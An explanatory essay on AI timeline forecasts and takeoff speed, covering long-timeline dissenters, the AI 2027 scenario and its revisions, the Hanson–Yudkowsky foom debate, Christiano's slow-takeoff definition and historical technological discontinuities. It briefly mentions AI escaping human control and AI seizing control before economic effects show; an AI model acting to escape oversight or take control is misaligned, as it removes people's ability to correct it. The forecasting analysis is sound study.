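# Long-timeline dissenters among people concerned about AI risk

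## Who the dissenters are and what they disagreed with

Long-timeline dissenters are researchers and forecasters in the debate about AI risk who expect human-level AI to come later, or to transform the world less abruptly, than many other participants do. The disagreement sharpened in 2025 and 2026, when leading AI companies and several independent forecasters expected AI to rival human experts before 2030, with some naming 2027. The dissenters mostly gave dates in the 2030s or 2040s. The extra years matter for preparation because founding a research field or negotiating an international agreement can easily take a decade.

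### Timelines, medians and milestones

In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and report a summary. This is most often the median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The median can be years later than the mode, the single most likely year, because these forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

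The philosopher Toby Ord uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as an example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030. The middle 80% of his forecast ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, so quoting only the median would make him seem much surer than he was.

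The choice of milestone can matter even more than the choice of summary. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warned that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median. Among AI academics the effect was larger still. A 2023 survey, which the forecasting group behind Kokotajlo's numbers cites in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), produced a median of 2047 under one definition of human-level AI and 2116 under another. Five milestones come up repeatedly:

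- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Full automation of remote work: AI can do every job that a person can do from a computer.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work.
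- Artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI can do roughly all the mental work that people can. The AI Futures Project means TED-AI when it gives dates for AGI; other people set the bar lower.

The first two cover only the work of AI companies, so AI could in principle pass them and still be unable to replace an accountant or a project manager. Their definitions are also somewhat loose. Cotra separates "parity", where losing the AI would slow a field more than losing the people, from "supremacy", where removing the people would speed it up. The definition of SAR above is close to parity, since it compares AI alone with people alone. But the AI Futures Project has also described SAR as the point when human researchers become obsolete, which is closer to supremacy.

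### The date and the speed are different questions

Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Whether forecasters expect human-level AI early or late, they can think takeoff will last anywhere from months to decades.

The AI Futures Project's model separates the question of when AI will automate coding from the question of how fast it will improve afterward. Its first stage estimates when coding will be automated. The second covers progress from there to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which also needs good research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves AI without human help. In some simulations, the third stage took a few months to reach superintelligence, which the group defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. In others, progress stalled and needed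 more computing power to continue. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, thought in December 2025 that AI would probably not automate coding before mid-2032, but he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of that milestone and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

The two questions affect each other. If AI research can speed up sharply once AI does most of it, every later milestone will come sooner, including the automation of ordinary office work. Much of the disagreement over dates is about this speedup.

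### AI 2027 and the revisions that followed

The view the dissenters rejected had prominent backers in industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Many people who took fast progress seriously still doubted dates that early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* described what would have to happen for Anthropic's official forecast to come true, and judged it unlikely.

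Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the fullest statement of the short-timeline view, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It is a scenario in dated episodes about a fictional company that uses its AI to automate its coding and then its research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. It has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

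The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' modal year, though many readers took it for a prediction. The authors' median years for AGI were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story in its published form, told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. On that reading, the team thought events would probably go slower.

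Over the next nine months the authors moved towards the dissenters. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Most of the change came from revisions to the group's own model rather than from disappointing AI progress. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because they now expected less help from AI before that point. Several newspapers overstated the change because, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they had compared the old modal year with the new median.

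Forecasts then began to move earlier again. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. That was still much faster than most people had expected when the scenario came out. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved earlier by about a year and a half.

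The main reason for the April change was a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR tracks each new model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, and he revised that to every four months. After seeing a new Anthropic model at work, he also decided that an Automated Coder would need to manage year-long tasks rather than three-year ones, a judgement that a sceptic could reasonably reject.

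The group's forecasts barely changed in August, and its members still disagreed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives their medians for an Automated Coder as November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive before October 2070.

Less than three months later the disagreement had largely disappeared. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of that by November 2026 below 4%. All six authors now expected a SAR in 2027, unless companies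 or governments deliberately slow development, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Until then, the earliest forecast among them had been Kokotajlo's, which gave even odds of a SAR before 2029.

The authors based this on several calculations. Extending the recent trend in research taste along a straight line gave a SAR in the second half of 2027. Extending what company staff reported about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027, after the authors discarded every simulated history that did not show the 1.7-fold speed-up. These results agree fairly well, but several rely on the same METR estimate. That estimate covers one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The authors published in a hurry because of the stakes, before they had worked out why their earlier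 model had gone wrong.

### How "long" became short

In 2025, a long-timeline dissenter could sound like an AI enthusiast to people outside the field. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, discussed this in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), the first essay in the newsletter *Rising Tide*. Toner recalled that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with "short" timelines saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. They argued that preparations might take that long and should begin at once. People with "long" timelines replied that there was no sign of such AI arriving within, say, 30 years, and that attention should go to the harms of existing systems, such as bias and surveillance. As late as 2016, one author wrote 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

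A 20-year forecast for AGI was once considered short, but by 2025 it was considered long. Forecasters' earlier estimates support Toner's point. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was around 2070, and in 2021 Lifland's was 2060. Ord notes that the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 within five years.

One reader objected that opinions had shifted only in technology circles. The reader described someone asking a room of computational physicists two months earlier whether AI could soon do their jobs. They had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader was right about whose opinions had shifted. The example also shows that the dissenters' disagreement with *AI 2027* is narrow, because both expect AI within a few decades that many experts in other fields did not expect to live to see.

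### Three groups of dissenters

The first group reasons from economics. Its best-known member is Ege Erdil, who used to work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and was a researcher at Google DeepMind by late 2026. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) described timelines of one to ten years as the field's "default position", which others had to argue against. He expected AI revenue growth to slow and shortages of computing power and data to hold back research. Matthew Barnett, another forecaster in this group, offered bets to people with short timelines and found that others had come to see him as "a long AI timelines guy". He then shortened his forecast, as *Updating my AI timelines* records.

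A second group doubts that takeoff will be sudden. Its arguments go back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could escape human control. They argued chiefly over whether a single AI project could quickly outpace the rest of the world, so much of Hanson's case could be right even if human-level AI came soon.

The third group thinks that some method will produce general intelligence, but not language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Steven Byrnes, who expects that method to resemble the learning processes of the human brain, has argued for this view in the most detail. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has similar doubts for different reasons. His *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* acknowledges that current systems are impressive in some areas of ability but argues that they do not cover all of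 them. It adds that a general intelligence, like a bridge, has to be engineered, and that a lack of obstacles is not enough to produce one.

Any one of these positions could be wrong without the others being wrong. A steep slowdown in AI revenue growth would support Erdil's view without showing that language models are a dead end, and a SAR built from language models in 2027 would be strong evidence against the third group's view whether or not a sudden takeoff followed.

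The dissenters also hold different views of the danger. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen writes as someone who wants to reduce the risk of human extinction and thinks others working on it put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Erdil rejects much of the usual account of the risk, but is included because he argues with its proponents on their own terms.

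### The forecasts side by side

The table gives forecasts from both camps, as well as from Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Dates in different rows are comparable only if they refer to the same milestone.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of the jobs then fully remote | Median 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 |
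| Lifland | April 2025 | AGI | Median 2031 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median about 20 years away (about 2045); about 30% within 10 years |
| Patel | 2025 | AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person, for any white-collar work | Median 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | AGI, meaning TED-AI | Median December 2030 |
| Lifland | January 2026 | AGI, meaning TED-AI | Median January 2035 |
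| Ord | 2026 | AI able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 |
| All authors of the AI Futures Project's update | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| All authors of the AI Futures Project's update | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
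| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |

Erdil's median has moved from about 2045 to 2040, but the two dates may refer to different events. The 2040 figure comes from Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an account of a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Patel's summary gives it as the date for "full automation" without defining the phrase. If it includes physical work as well as remote work, Erdil's view has shifted by more than five years, because he would now expect a harder milestone at an earlier date.

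Erdil and Kokotajlo both estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress that feeds on itself as AI improves AI, would produce AI better than every human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%. Erdil attributed the gap to a single issue, whether better algorithms could drive such an explosion while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he anticipated, including that a 20% chance was already reason enough for the world to need a serious plan.

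## Robin Hanson's case against a sudden takeoff, from 2008 onward

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI could improve itself explosively, in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared. They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the second debate. Jane Street planned a new panel on the same question for October 2026, with Erdil and Kokotajlo, who also disagree about it, among the speakers, according to a sponsor's notice in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026).

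Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that people should already be thinking about the danger. They disagreed about "foom", which Yudkowsky defined as a local jump in ability, over weeks or hours, to an AI far smarter than anything else around. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

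Hanson objected mainly to the word "local". His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Ability comes from many small innovations and a large stock of accumulated knowledge, and only rarely from a single big insight.
2. Innovations spread to rivals through copying, trade and leaks.
3. So no single project can get far ahead of the rest of the world.

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky spoke for a motion that stated the disagreement more precisely. It held that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. By Hanson's count, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, though Hanson added that contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

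### Small innovations and big insights

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. He thought the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

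In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right. No one expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build a city that makes all the others obsolete, and he thought minds were similar.

Hanson distinguished an AI system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small pieces it accumulates. He suspected that content mattered more, which made him sympathetic to Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson also worked out what the opposite view would require. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by 2^20, or about a million. He thought even that was nowhere near enough for a takeover, and he saw no sign of such a dense run of insights in AI research.

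Yudkowsky replied by comparing humans with chimpanzees. By his figures, the two species share 95% of their DNA and a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person. Evolution applied fairly steady pressure to brains over millions of years and did not need ten times as long for each new step towards modern humans. Yudkowsky argued that if brain design had sharply diminishing returns, they should have shown up before evolution reached human intelligence. A modest change to a mind might therefore produce an enormous change in what it can do.

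Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, since a few million years leaves time for a long chain of adaptations. Hanson thought a fourfold difference in brain size fell far short of showing that returns do not diminish. I think the comparison shows that small differences in design can have very large effects, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly engineers will find the right ones.

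Yudkowsky was harsher about Cyc. He said that a chess program would still play chess if you replaced its English words with random labels, but almost nothing in Cyc would still work after the same change. Hanson answered that a person who heard and spoke only random labels could not hold a conversation either.

### Whether innovations spread

Hanson listed more than a dozen conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on common suppliers all narrow the gap. He found history encouraging on this point. The first successful form of life on Earth left no trace of any rival, but farming and industry spread with much less inequality between the first to have them and everyone else. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information becoming much easier to copy.

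On this view, humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because, once early humans had stumbled on better brains, they had almost no way to pass the genes to another species. Ideas, however, spread among humans by imitation and conversation. Hanson asked what barrier would make advances in AI spread more like genes between species than like ideas among humans.

Yudkowsky offered two arguments. The first was that AI systems with different designs cannot easily exchange what they have learned. Two programs might each form a concept of an apple but store it in a form the other cannot use. In 2008 a programmer starting a new AI project could obtain raw data but could not buy ready-made understanding. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to a system with different code.

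The second barrier was between AIs and people. Even if AIs traded improvements freely among themselves, no one could install a better algorithm in a human brain. People would be like a country that cannot adopt any of its neighbours' new technologies.

This second barrier seems to me the stronger of the two, but it does not support the claim in dispute. Even if Hanson is right that no single AI would outrun the rest, people could still fall behind all of them. Yudkowsky pointed this out, and said it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep up with each other than that humans would keep up with AIs. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would be reluctant to undermine these by turning on people.

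### Whether self-improvement feeds on itself

Yudkowsky's central argument was about feedback. If you own a bond and spend the interest every year, your total earnings, y, grow linearly, as y = m·t, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. If you instead put each payment into more bonds, growth depends on what you have already accumulated and is therefore exponential, as dy/dt = m·y, where m is now the interest rate.

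In Yudkowsky's account, the history of technology resembles a more complicated version of the first case. Human brains produce inventions that make further inventions easier, but the brains stay much the same. An AI that can rewrite its own thinking methods changes the inventor itself. Yudkowsky expected this process either to die out, because each improvement made too little further improvement possible, or to explode, because each made enough possible. Eurisko, Lenat's 1980s program that modified some of its own rules, had died out in this way. A steady rise at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

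He also had a simple model of researchers who run on the computers they design. With human researchers, computing power, y, grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so dy/dt = k·y, where k is a constant. If the researchers' speed also rises in proportion to computing power, the equation becomes dy/dt = k·y², and y goes to infinity at a finite date. (Yudkowsky wrote a steeper equation, dy/dt = e^y, whose solution also does this.) He did not mean the infinity literally. The model stops applying when computers reach limits that would also have slowed human engineers.

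Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive because it left so much out. For example, better transport allows a more specialised economy, which develops better transport, and rising populations contain more inventors. Economies have dozens of such loops, and the usual result is still exponential growth, because people take the easy gains first. He compared Yudkowsky's choice between fizzling out and exploding to a start-up's business plan. The founders try many models of demand and find that some give slow growth and others give billions in profit, so they recommend investing even if the chance of billions is only 0.1%. Hanson thought an investor should notice how rarely a million-dollar investment has returned billions.

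Yudkowsky thought this missed the difference between one invention helping another and an inventor redesigning itself. Both men were arguing about how much further improvement each improvement makes possible after the easy ones have been made, and neither could measure it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on speed than the word "foom" suggests. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. A two-year rise to superintelligence is well within the range the AI Futures Project now considers, so current forecasts of a fast takeoff are often slower than the one Hanson originally argued against.

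### Growth modes

Hanson based his alternative forecast on economic history. He divided the human past into long periods of roughly steady exponential growth, which he called growth modes, separated by short transitions. The table shows how long the world economy took to double, using rounded figures from his work.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 230,000 years | – |
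| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |
| Next mode, if comparable | About three weeks to three months | 60 to 250 times |

The last row divides the present doubling time of 15 years, or 180 months, by each of the earlier speed-ups. A speed-up of 60 gives three months, and one of 250 gives about three weeks. The result depends on how one fits the historical data. In one fit in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, industry doubles output about every six years, and the next doubling time is one to two weeks. Hanson usually put it at a week to a month.

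An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by just under 5% a year. One that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, and one that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold. Hanson thought the change from the old rate to the new one would take a few years at most. So although he doubted a sudden takeoff, he expected the sharpest economic acceleration in history. His forecast, like Paul Christiano's later definition of a slow takeoff, is gradual only compared with foom.

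Hanson expected this growth to be worldwide because farming and industry had spread, and because a modern economy depends on suppliers and customers everywhere. A company with a new kind of machine worker would still need other firms' chips, power stations and factories, and would have reasons to sell to them.

The obvious weakness is that the pattern consists of two jumps. Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson was extending a curve past a change in whatever produced it. Hanson's forecast for the next mode was the same whether it came from self-improving AI or from drugs that each added five IQ points, and Yudkowsky thought it must be much too slow for the AI and much too fast for the drugs. Hanson put the probability that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. That seems about right to me for a pattern with so few examples. The growth modes are still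 a reason to take very fast growth seriously, but they are little help in predicting who would control it.

### Why he expected AI to be late

Hanson could date the next transition only loosely from the growth modes. He thought it was perhaps already due, and would be substantially overdue in another century. For a separate reason, he thought AI written by programmers would take longer than that.

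From about 2012, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. He asked about the past because people know what they have seen in their own field better than they can predict progress in other fields. A typical answer was 5% to 10%, and most of the researchers had noticed no acceleration.

At a constant pace, a field that covers 10% of the distance in 20 years needs 200 years (20 ÷ 0.10) to cover all of it, and one that covers 5% needs 400 years (20 ÷ 0.05). Since 20 of those years had already passed, 180 to 380 remained.

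The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. If progress instead doubles each decade, a researcher who reports 5% over two decades saw about 1.7% in the first and 3.3% in the second. The next four decades bring 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3%, so the field reaches 100% in just under 40 years. Starting from 10%, it takes about 30. If the pace doubles every five years, the wait is only 16 to 21 years, which from 2012 means between 2028 and 2033. The researchers' impression that progress was not accelerating therefore matters more than their percentages, and people easily get such impressions wrong because exponential growth looks flat early on.

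The sample was also small and informal, and anyone able to look back over 20 years had to have entered the field by the early 1990s. That favours people who had spent their careers on methods that were about to be surpassed. Asking about each subfield separately also assumes that each advances at its own pace, whereas language models later advanced translation, question answering and programming together. And "percentage of the distance" has no agreed unit. I would put very little weight on the estimate of 200 to 400 years, though the survey is decent evidence that the older methods were making little progress.

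Hanson still did not expect machine intelligence to take centuries, because he thought brain emulation would get there first. A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would have to scan the brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell responds to signals, and run the model on a large enough computer, but they would not need a theory of how intelligence works. In 2008 Hanson thought reasonable trend projections put this two to six decades away, between 2028 and 2068, while most older AI researchers he listened to thought direct programming would take many decades to succeed.

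Emulation would also explain the jump in growth. In Haggstrom's (2013) summary, people could cheaply copy minds onto computers, which would quickly and vastly change the labour market and the whole economy. Training a new worker takes about 20 years today, but firms could make more ems as fast as they could make computers. Hanson developed the idea at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016).

### The 2008 claims in 2026

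Hanson's guess that emulation would come first looks wrong. The period he predicted does not begin until 2028, but no one has emulated a human brain yet, and AI trained on text and other data already does much of the work he expected emulations to do.

Yudkowsky was just as wrong about method. In 2008 he said he was emphatically not using neural networks, and he mocked people who hoped to reach AI by running the best available network on a computer as powerful as a brain. He thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insight. Language models are neural networks that their makers do not fully understand, and much of their improvement has come from more data and computing power. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised faster and earlier than his earlier view suggested.

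Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky clearly won the dispute over content and architecture. Hanson was right that an AI needs an enormous stock of knowledge, but wrong to think Cyc's way of acquiring it was promising. Models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, which fits Yudkowsky's view that the ability to learn is what matters.

Yudkowsky did better on generality, since the most capable systems have turned out to be general ones. He doubted that anyone could build an AI with human-like skill at biology research, for example, without building something that could learn many other jobs, just as no economy can make toasters and nothing else. He contrasted this with a future of many specialised AIs, a view he attributed to Hanson while warning that he might have misread him.

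Those systems developed more as Hanson expected. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a scenario in which programmers improve an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI cannot redesign itself. He allowed that this could happen but said it would count against him to some degree. The scenario is a fair description of language models up to the mid-2020s. Several companies also built similar models within a short time of one another, and sharing between models has proved easier in one respect than Yudkowsky expected, because a developer can train one model on another's outputs even if their internal designs differ.

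Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models included more workers but never faster or better ones, and he doubted that a crowd exchanging words could match a single larger mind. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel estimated that a person working normal hours would need about 4,000 years to think as much as the agents did. That is 0.4 years, or about 830 working hours, per agent. So each agent worked less than ten times as fast as a person, and the rest of the speed came from having 10,000 of them. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told Patel that many agents are less efficient than one because no single agent has the full context. Splitting up the work does carry the penalty Yudkowsky described, but it was small enough that the agents still solved the problem.

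Hanson kept his position despite progress in language models. In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, he argued in the magazine *Quillette* against a moratorium on AI development. He still thought foom unlikely, because it required one system to find a far better way to improve itself that worked on a very wide range of tasks and that rivals failed to copy, without its owners noticing in time. He has also argued that falling birth rates could badly slow innovation later this century, which would greatly delay human-level AI if it had not arrived by then.

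Hanson's claim about locality has held up so far, but its hardest test has barely begun, because both men were arguing about what happens once AI does much of the work of AI research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is the first strong evidence that this is happening, but it cannot show whether Anthropic's rivals are speeding up at the same rate.

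## Why a gradual takeoff need not be a late one

A "slow takeoff" is one with a long period between AI that is already changing the economy and AI far more powerful than that. Readers often take the phrase to mean that powerful AI is a long way off, but a person could expect a gradual takeoff that begins next year, or a sudden one in 2045.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent a training method behind modern chatbots, defined the gradual view precisely in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and an eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling.

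To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow by about 19% a year, several times its usual rate. Older usage in the field was quite different. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Bostrom would have called much of what Christiano calls "slow" takeoff "moderate".

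Christiano thought a slow takeoff would make AI matter sooner. Suppose two people both expect superintelligence in 2040. The one who expects a sudden takeoff can think 2038 will look much like today, but the one who expects a gradual takeoff must think AI will be transforming the economy some years before 2040. Weaker AI could also make superintelligence itself arrive sooner. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten piece on Tom Davidson's research, describes early systems speeding up AI research a little and later ones speeding it up many times over, so the last stages take much less time than they would at today's pace.

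### Why weaker versions should come first

Christiano's main argument has two premises:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so someone usually builds it first.
2. A slightly worse version of AGI would have almost as large an effect on the economy and on military power as AGI itself.

It follows that somewhat weaker AI will already be making the economy grow very fast before any AI can make it double in a year. Christiano guessed that AI capable of producing 50% annual growth would come years, rather than months or decades, before AI capable of producing 100%. At 50% a year, output doubles in about 20 months, so two years of such growth would meet his definition.

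In discussions after a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano put the probability of a slow takeoff at about 70%. Kokotajlo put it at 30%.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is more doubtful. Crude cars existed for years without displacing horses. People paid little attention to cars until they were good enough, then switched quickly. If early AGI resembles early cars, weaker versions will exist but have little effect.

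A related worry is that an AI that crosses some threshold of general intelligence might go from being useful only for narrow tasks to being able to learn almost anything. Christiano expected AI to cross any such threshold long before it was good enough to transform the economy. He also saw no reason to think that AGI depends on one missing ingredient. He argued that before an AI could improve itself quickly, a weaker AI would already be improving itself more slowly.

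### The chimpanzee objection

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was Yudkowsky's 2008 comparison between humans and chimpanzees. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats a jump in ability like the one from chimpanzees to humans as one of two main reasons to expect a sudden takeoff, along with self-improvement. Christiano agreed that if an AI slightly worse than AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would not be very useful, and takeoff would probably be fast.

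Christiano answered that evolution had never selected for science or technology. It favoured individuals who left more descendants in the short run, and the success of human groups was largely a side effect. Chimpanzees are bad at science partly because they were never selected for it. AI developers select for usefulness, so Christiano expected the system just short of AGI to be far more useful than a chimpanzee. He thought such a system would almost certainly give its owner a decisive advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018.

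This answer assumes that developers will not miss the kind of simple improvement that evolution missed. One comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out that simple changes that make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture probably existed, since humans evolved. The argument therefore depends on whether AI developers would overlook the equivalent changes for long. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply in detail, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and noted that even Christiano's version of takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

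Companies now spend enormous sums on making AI useful, which supports Christiano's answer for the methods they are working on. His answer is much weaker for a method that hardly anyone is pursuing, because a simple improvement to that method could go unnoticed for years.

### What the economic test measures

One advantage of defining takeoff by world output is that economists already measure it, but this definition can also classify steady progress as sudden. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI can do everything people can, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays fixed at 1, and AI output triples every year.

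| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. Over the four years before that, it grows 1.98-fold, just short of doubling, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI output grows at a constant rate, tripling every year. If human output also grows by 3% a year, total output grows about 2.2-fold over those four years, and the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the takeoff is fast with or without the 3% growth in human output.

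The definition also requires the economy to keep operating long enough for the test to finish. If AI took control before output had ever doubled in a year, the test would have no result. For safety, a sudden change in AI's abilities matters more than when that change shows up in economic statistics.

### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Christiano thought the history of technology mostly supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Researchers at AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, tried to check how common such exceptions are. The project ran from at least 2015 to 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019), and Kokotajlo was one of the main contributors.

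The group looked for technologies that might have progressed abruptly, and offered to pay members of the public who suggested good cases. According to the science magazine Discover, a suggestion should ideally include measurements over time, such as the energy released per unit mass of explosive. The sample therefore leans towards technologies that people already thought had progressed abruptly.

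For each trend, the researchers fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to past progress. They then calculated how many years ahead of that trend a new development was. If a measure grows exponentially at rate r and jumps from x₀ to x₁ after a time t, the size of the jump in years is:

ln(x₁/x₀)/r − t

Explosives are an extreme example. Over about a thousand years, their power rose from around half that of the same weight of TNT to twice that, doubling about once every 500 years. An early nuclear bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. That is another 11 doublings, which would have taken roughly 5,600 years at the old rate.

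*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 38 trends. Ten events clearly broke from at least one trend and put it more than a century ahead. Besides nuclear weapons, they included the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor that worked at over 90 kelvin when the previous record was around 30. Another five events were clear jumps of between 10 and 100 years. A further 48 departed from the fitted trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too short or noisy for this to mean much.

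The choice of curve could make a large difference. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that.

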